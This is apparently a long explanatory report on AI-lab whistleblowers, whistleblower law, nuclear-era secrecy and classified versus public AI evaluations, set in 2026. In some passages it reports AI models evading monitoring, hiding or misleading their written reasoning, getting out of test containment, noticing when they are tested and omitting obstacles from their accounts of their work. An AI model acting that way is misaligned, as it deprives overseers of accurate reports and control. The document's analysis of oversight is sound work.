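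During those last twelve days, the public knew roughly what Anthropic planned to do but not which organisations would get the model, what safeguards would apply or how the model had behaved in testing. These details mattered to a dispute over who should have access. According to Fortune, some security experts and open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. But a general release would also have given attackers the same tool while thousands of flaws remained unfixed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that, whatever the right decision was, it was striking how much depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". The leak gave critics early notice of Anthropic's decision, but not the evidence or any formal way to challenge it.

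## Employees' accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

From September to November 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke out repeatedly, some by name and others anonymously. Such accounts are usually harder to check than the Mythos leak, because they may rest on a meeting or an internal test that left no public record. The Mythos leak consisted of Anthropic's own files, so readers could later compare the draft with the company's published reports. But employees can reveal things that companies rarely announce, such as whether the people who test the models trust the people who decide on launches.

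### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of his shares at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

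In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

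VentureBeat printed the full letter. Its signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, support open debate, and give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, but if that failed, they wanted companies not to punish employees who went public, even with confidential information about risks.

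### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

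Stanciuc's account of the resignation includes no test result or unreported incident. In a reply to the account, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic didn't have a plan deserves more trust than the 10% figure. No test can produce a probability of extinction, so the 10% is one well-informed person's guess. But Hubinger is in a very good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had little to gain professionally by admitting that it didn't. He was also talking about future systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, he considered current models low-risk, which is consistent with Anthropic's August risk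 report.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's official reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's culture was "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

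Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

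In the passages that these outlets quote, Robinson does not accuse OpenAI of publishing false results. A system card can be accurate about every test even if the team had too little time to choose better tests. Robinson was unusually well placed to see such a lack of time, which readers can't detect from the card.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each posted a short explanation on X.

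| Employee | Relevant work | Reason the employee reports | Employee's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes |
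| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | The letter gives no specific reason | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI responded the next day, saying "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not describe the specific violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

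Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired all three, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email meant for someone else, and Balesni agrees that he shared edited material outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether these actions broke any clear rule and about why OpenAI fired the three. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

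Parts of both accounts could be true. OpenAI may not have objected to Korbak talking to METR, but may have objected seriously to something he told them. In that case, he could be right that OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, and OpenAI could be right that it did not fire him for raising concerns. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the policies in force at the time, the messages and the findings of the investigation, none of which OpenAI has published.

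The three have given much more detail than OpenAI has, and the company's records could disprove some of it, such as Wang's request to IT. That counts somewhat in their favour. But they have their own reputations to defend, and employers often keep quiet about personnel matters for legal reasons. Their statement that OpenAI was developing policies "in real time" makes the company's claim of clear rules less convincing, but it also suggests that Korbak may have had no written rule authorising everything he did.

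OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 dismissal Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, said the company had objected to a document he shared with three outside researchers for comment. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases make it more plausible that OpenAI is intolerant of dissent, but the explanation for each is disputed, and even together they don't give an outsider proof.

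The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it included METR among the four assessors it announced in November. The three also feared that colleagues would stop raising concerns, which is almost impossible to check from outside because nobody can count the concerns that employees kept to themselves. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats took this second fear seriously enough to ask Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models until independent oversight existed.

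### The earlier leak about Astra

On 1 September, The Information published an article based on a leak about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The letter's three writers deny being the source and say the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies would share.

The concerns were about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers have people or other programs read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour. This monitoring stops working if the model leaves out important steps or writes misleading ones.

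The three neither confirmed nor ruled out the article's technical explanation, referring to its "supposed" new architectures. But they confirmed that monitorability had dropped in "Astra-class models", writing that Korbak had worked on finding the cause. They also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that this kind of monitoring was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

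US senator Blumenthal (2026) had already written to Altman on 9 September about press reports that changes had made Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. He was also worried by new evidence that OpenAI's agents had evaded monitoring more widely in the summer than the company had first disclosed. The letter put these questions on the public record, but it is not further evidence that the press reports are accurate.

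### The Axios report of 24 November

The broadest anonymous account is Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 2026). More than two dozen sources told her that internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Her headline describes the models as "too powerful to ever release", but the article is more cautious. Mills writes that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and that the models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

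The report mixes claims about models with opinions about what companies should do:

| Claim | Fact or opinion | Model, test or number given by the sources | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Factual | None | Strong, from mathematics |
| These models are hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests | Factual but vague | None | Partial, from the companies' disclosures about earlier incidents |
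| The most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning | Factual | None | Partial, from tests of a released model |
| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training them | Factual | None | The companies' replies are consistent with it |
| Many employees think the models can't be released safely | A factual claim about people's opinions | "Many" | None that would show how many |
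| Executives will choose profits over safety | A fear about the future | None | Unsettled |

The first claim is the easiest to confirm. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the models are extraordinarily good at mathematics, but they don't establish the separate claim that the models are hard to control.

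The claim about containment would matter most to the public, and it is also the vaguest. Mills's phrase, "difficult, if not impossible", could describe a model that got out of one badly built test environment once in fifty attempts, or one that would get out of any environment anyone built. If a source told a reporter this about Osprey, the invented model from earlier sections, the reader would need to know how many times the developer had tried to contain it, whether the safeguards were on and whether anyone had since fixed the environment.

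The public record lends the claim some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed breakouts in the summer. California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. These are allegations about models from July, and they don't show whether the models of late November were harder to control.

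OpenAI's documents from November are more specific but cover a different model. The company announced that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Mowshowitz quotes the system card as reporting that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The last two findings are consistent with the Axios report, but the results overall are more mixed than the account Mills's sources gave.

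In the article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. These statements are some evidence against the fear that executives will always put profit first, although Anthropic didn't say how long the delays were or what they cost.

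Five days later, AISI wrote to the British prime minister with a similar concern about losing control. Unlike Mills's sources, AISI gave its warning under its own name. But the two accounts may not be independent, because AISI's staff could have read the article or spoken to some of the same people.

It is also hard to tell how common the sources' views are. Mills doesn't say how many of her "more than two dozen" sources worked at each company, and some of the people she describes as discussing the issue worked at neither. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% thought the models unsafe to release, a reporter could still find 100 who did. A petition on pacing AI development is better evidence of how widespread concern is at OpenAI, because 394 employees signed it, according to Korbak and colleagues. But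 somebody can want slower development without believing that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

The Axios article mostly adds news about people, such as employees' arguments over whether to stop training, which system cards and risk reports don't normally cover. It also drew attention to unreleased models 82 days before the deadline for Anthropic's next periodic risk report, 14 February 2027.

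Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier, which gives readers a partial way to test the claims sooner. Anthropic decides when the 30 days start, but if it had made such a finding on the day of the Axios report, the analysis would be due by 24 December. If none appears, the sources may have exaggerated, or Anthropic may have judged the same evidence differently.

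### What the law protects

An employee who wants to report a danger without talking to a newspaper has several legal channels. Suppose that in January 2027 an engineer at Osprey's developer discovers that the model, which only staff can use so far, often gets past its monitoring. The model hasn't hurt anyone, and the engineer doesn't think the company has broken any law.

California's SB 53 comes closest to what the 2024 signatories wanted. It protects an employee who reports a reasonable belief that a frontier developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. Developers can't prevent such reports by contract, so an exit agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making one.

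Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors and officers at least every quarter. An employee who alleges retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons even without the report. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove why a company fired them, and this rule addresses that problem.

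But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies if monitoring Osprey is part of the job, but perhaps not if the job is to make the model run faster. Contractors don't qualify. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee who foresaw an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not have met that standard.

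The law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to reporters or outside evaluators. Korbak's job probably qualified him for protection, but SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to METR in itself. It might have protected him for raising concerns about catastrophic risk with his managers.

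An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. This can be hard to judge in advance. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, while the attack it concerns fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. An employee who had checked only SB 53 might have wrongly concluded there was nothing illegal to report.

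The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and both current and former employees, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. This applies if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation.

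The directive still requires a suspected breach, though this includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Osprey isn't on the market in January, so the AI Act may not yet cover the problem and the engineer may have no breach to report. The engineer's position would improve after Osprey's release in June, because the developer would then have a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. An engineer in Dublin could rely on the Irish version of the directive, but one in San Francisco who sent the AI Office the same report would probably have no European protection against dismissal in the United States.

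US federal protections are narrower. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at publicly traded companies, which have included Anthropic since November, who report suspected securities fraud. An engineer could use this if the company had misled investors about Osprey, but not simply because the model was dangerous. Federal law also gives people immunity for confidentially revealing trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

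The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would cover employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger broke no law. The engineer would be covered regardless of their exact job, and the danger would not have to reach California's catastrophic threshold. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging lawmakers to expand the proposals before them. As introduced, the bill would protect the engineer for taking the evidence to a regulator or a member of Congress, but not for giving it to Axios.

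## Nuclear secrecy and the rules of classification

An engineer who gives a company's secrets to a reporter can be fired and sued, and can also go to prison if the secrets are classified. The US classification system took shape mainly in the early Cold War, when officials worried most about nuclear weapons secrets. The same rules now cover some tests of AI models.

### How classification works

Most of the rules come from presidents, not Congress. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

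- the official has "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing;
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information belongs to one of eight categories, such as intelligence activities, weapons of mass destruction, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security;
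- the official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

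Most people who mark documents as secret never decide whether the information in them should be secret. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. These carried-over markings made up 94% of classification actions in the early 1990s, according to *Rethinking Classification*, part of a 1997 report by the Moynihan Commission, which Congress had set up to study government secrecy. In 1995, fewer than 5,400 people could make the original decision to classify information, but about three million could carry markings over. A careless decision by one of the 5,400 could therefore spread to thousands of documents.

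The official must also choose a date or event that ends the secrecy. If no earlier date suits, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. Key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years or longer. A leak doesn't end classification, so officials may be unable to discuss information that newspapers have already published.

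The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The ban is hard to enforce from outside. People with clearance can challenge a classification, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system, can order an agency to release information. But the agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal. A member of the public can request a review of a document only by describing it well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that the document exists.

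Nuclear information has a separate classification system. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, such data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it. The executive order's deadlines don't apply to it. The Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access* made the same point about an earlier order with similar deadlines.

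Suppose a government laboratory tests Osprey, the invented model from earlier sections, in January 2027 and finds that it can break into the control systems of power stations. An official could classify that result, and under the ten-year default it would stay secret until January 2037. If Osprey instead wrote an undisclosed detail of how a nuclear bomb works, the text would arguably be Restricted Data immediately, with no release date.

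### How much the government overclassifies

Nearly everyone who has studied the system agrees that it keeps too much secret, but they disagree enormously about how much. The Moynihan Commission collected most of these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO, for more than a decade before 1997 | 1–10% of classified documents are unnecessarily classified | ISOO oversees the system |
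| Defense Department's inspector general, 1995 | Needless classification does not explain the size of the department's holdings | An internal review |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About 90% of classified material would no longer qualify | Under a new system that the staff was proposing |
| Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official | Only 10% of classification legitimately protects secrets | One person's estimate |
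| Senator John Kerry, 1993 | At most a couple of hundred pages, among thousands of documents, still mattered | Files about missing soldiers and prisoners of war, judged by their current importance |

ISOO reported about 3.5 million classification actions for 1995. The number of unnecessary actions would be 35,000 if the rate were 1% and 3.15 million if it were 90%. The total is itself very rough, and one action could cover a single page or several hundred. The Commission concluded that attempts at a precise figure might be futile.

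The estimates also use different standards. A document can meet every formal condition for classification and still not need to be secret. The National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), from a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, describes this as the larger problem. Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 without defining overclassification. With different standards, a strict auditor and a sceptical senator could read the same files and truthfully report overclassification rates of 5% and 90%.

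The Commission's examples are more convincing than the percentages. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family day because the person who signed it was under cover, though the memo would have been unclassified without the name. Another agency classified an entire meeting agenda because of one unimportant word. When the Commission's staff asked why certain slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Kerry's complaint was more serious. The Moynihan Commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes him as saying that the documents he reviewed were more often secret "to hide negative political information" than to protect real secrets.

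Protecting classified information cost the government and industry over $5.6 billion in 1995, not counting the CIA. The Moynihan Commission thought that excessive secrecy made real secrets less safe, because people lose respect for a system that hides trivial things and become more willing to leak. It cited a 1970 Defense Department task force which found that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion". Stifling criticism is a particular danger with AI evaluations, since outside critics have often found the weak points in a test.

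The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Moynihan commission calls overhaul secrecy system* that the Moynihan Commission wanted a law to govern classification, a ten-year limit that agencies could extend only by recertifying the need, and a national declassification centre. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, testified in 2016 that most of its recommendations "never happened". The 2009 order carried out a few of them. It set up the centre and requires people who copy classification markings to identify themselves and take training every two years.

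### The Smyth Report

By 1944, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, knew they couldn't keep the bomb secret once they used it. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and many of them would want to talk. That spring the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account for the public. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

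Some people wanted the report to inform the public, while others wanted it to limit further disclosure. In the preface to the report, officially titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Smyth wrote that citizens can decide policy wisely "only if they are informed". Groves wrote in his foreword that the book contained everything security allowed, and that anyone who disclosed more without authorisation faced severe penalties. In a 1962 article, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled that officials in charge of secrecy had favoured a fairly full account because it would set a limit and help them stop others from disclosing more.

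Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on a test for each fact. It had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- competent scientists already knew it or could work it out;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
- about 15 competent people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

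The Smyth Report's censors readily passed basic nuclear physics but cut most of the engineering. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) says they removed the work on implosion (squeezing the bomb's core with explosives), the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. The report gave two paragraphs to the Hanford site, which made the plutonium and used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves also wanted the report to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

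One cut backfired. The first printing included a sentence alluding to a process in which fission by-products "poison" a reactor and can shut it down. Groves had the sentence removed from the Princeton edition. Soviet translators noticed the difference, which showed them that the problem was important. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of the translation for its scientists and engineers.

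The public learned that the project existed, how large it was and roughly what physics it relied on. That was enough for a real argument in 1946 over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, which ended with a civilian commission. Smyth found it hard to see how that argument could have taken place with less information. But the public got no say in whether to use the bomb, because the report came out only afterwards. The report also left a lasting impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, and angry chemists and metallurgists wrote to Smyth about it for years.

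How much the remaining secrecy protected is less clear. Smyth argued that the biggest disclosure was Hiroshima itself, which proved that a bomb could work. He thought any large industrial country could then build one eventually, and that secrecy might have delayed it by a few months, or a year or two. The United States released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union soon built one. Smyth was defending his own work, and not everyone agreed. Lewis Strauss, a member of the new commission, called the report a serious breach of security. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, thought its details invaluable to a country just starting out, because they showed which approaches worked. He still considered publication wise, because he thought total silence would have led to more leaks. Since the Soviet Union also had spies inside the project, it is impossible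 to say how much the report itself helped the Soviet program.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, a freelancer named Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and said that his information was already public. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

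The government wanted to protect only a few concepts in the article. The defence experts in *The United States vs. The Progressive* said that eleven lines of the manuscript described the basic secret, and argued that many competent scientists could work the secret out from public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe swore on the government's behalf that the public literature did not contain the design.

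In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government, which wanted to stop the publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires advanced industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one, at a time when only five countries had such a bomb. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later.

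A weakness of Warren's comparison is that the same reasoning would justify suppressing nearly anything connected with nuclear weapons, since even a tiny chance of annihilation outweighs almost any harm to free speech. The strength of the comparison depends on how much the article raised the risk, and the experts disagreed about that. Some earlier evidence favoured the magazine. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, and they apparently produced a credible design after three person-years of work. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because a hydrogen bomb is considerably harder to design.

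The order silenced the magazine for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he couldn't confirm or deny whether other published material matched the article, which made the case hard to explain. Then newspapers printed similar information from another source, and the government dropped the suit. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

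Secrecy delayed publication by about eight months at most, and the lawsuit probably spread the secret further than the magazine could have alone. The lawsuit also gave the editors the confirmation they had asked for, because Bethe stated in his affidavit that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of the weapon. It is hard to know whether the article helped any country build a bomb, since a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

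Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was right about most policy questions, such as how many bombs to build. But the article was partly about secrecy itself, and its main argument was that a private citizen could find the supposed secret. Readers couldn't test that argument without seeing what Morland had found.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

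A language model trained on a large part of the internet is in some ways in Morland's position. It has no clearance, but it may be able to combine public facts into something the government considers secret. Developers can't easily test for this themselves, because staff without clearance don't know which answers are correct and a proper answer key would contain Restricted Data.

Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear risks. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with NNSA since February 2024 and did not publish the results of these tests. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers of the card could compare the model's biology scores with those of earlier models,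 but they had no nuclear scores.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a safeguard developed with NNSA, a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. That figure doesn't measure what the model could do without the filter.

NNSA has good reasons to keep the details of these tests secret. If it published a model's answers and marked the correct ones, it would repeat the mistake of the *Progressive* lawsuit by confirming which public guesses were right. A short verdict would reveal much less if it gave only the model version, the date, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model gave significantly more help than public sources do. This would resemble Smyth's test, which let readers learn what the project had done without learning how to repeat it. NNSA could delay publishing a bad verdict until the developer had fixed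 the problem.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The comparison with nuclear secrecy works best for tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, because a bomb design is equally dangerous whether a person or a model writes it down. It works less well for other AI capabilities, such as hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order from June 2026, extends classification to these too by requiring a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.

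The government ran the Manhattan Project and controlled almost everything anyone learned from it, but private companies make most discoveries about AI capabilities. If a company tests its own model with its own money, the result generally doesn't meet the executive order's second condition, so officials usually can't classify it. They could ask the company to keep quiet, or Congress could create a "born classified" category for AI. Such a law would face a constitutional challenge, and the *Progressive* case offers little guidance on the outcome, because the government dropped the suit before an appeals court could rule.

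A physical barrier also reinforced nuclear secrecy. A country with a perfect bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, and producing either took huge factories. Smyth wrote that other countries would need an enormous engineering and industrial effort, whatever they learned from American publications or from spies. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money and computing power, but using one doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network cost a median of $168 each. Once someone steals a model's weights or a company releases them, attackers face no equivalent of a plutonium shortage.

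Rivals also catch up faster. AISI estimated in July that two freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The default classification period of ten years is 17 to 30 times as long. For most of that period, classification would hide very little from capable adversaries, who could run similar tests on their own models, but it could still keep the public from learning what officials had known and when.

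A few months of secrecy can still be worth having, especially when someone uses the time to fix something. Warren wrote that "time itself may be very important", and this is truer of software than of bombs, because defenders can use a delay to repair flaws. Anthropic's partners did so before the public knew what Mythos could do.

Nuclear secrecy and AI secrecy differ most in what the public already knows. In 1979, the public knew that hydrogen bombs existed and could destroy a city, so people could debate them without Morland's eleven lines. If a government classifies an evaluation that shows a new AI capability, it may be hiding that the capability exists. Voters then can't debate how to regulate it, and hospitals can't prepare for it.

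The existing rules already let an official end classification at an event instead of a date, which would suit AI risk assessments better. A result about Osprey's hacking could become public once the affected companies had repaired their systems, or once a freely downloadable model could do the same thing. The instructions for an attack could stay secret longer.

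## The US move from public to classified AI testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and assigned the main decisions about it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Until then, the best-known US government tests of AI models came from CAISI, a civilian centre that published some of its results with scores and methods. CAISI still publishes a few evaluations, but only of Chinese models.

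### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's report of 1 May on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much a short public evaluation can contain. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to this set in advance, so it couldn't pick benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine use problems that aren't public.

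CAISI combined the scores using a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each problem as an exam question. The method estimates a model's ability, θ, and a problem's difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the problem is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI converted ability into points, with each additional 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success.

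| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| CAISI's private software test | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Overall ability, in points | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. On a problem that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

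According to DeepSeek's figures, its model was level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The models were close in science and mathematics, so most of the gap came from the tests of hacking and abstract reasoning and the private software test, none of which DeepSeek's report had included.

Because CAISI published its methods, readers can find weak points in its evaluation. Hacking counts for a fifth of the overall score but is measured by only one benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result on it from a subset of the problems. CAISI also set a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles. AISI has found that hacking scores often keep rising well beyond that budget, so CAISI may have understated what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with any of these models.

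### Evaluations that stayed private

CAISI has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations. It published six between September 2025 and September 2026, all of Chinese models. In the first, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. At least four in five of the evaluations have no public report, even if the total includes all six and the tests of two American models that CAISI's predecessor ran with AISI in 2024.

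Much of this secrecy predates Trump's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

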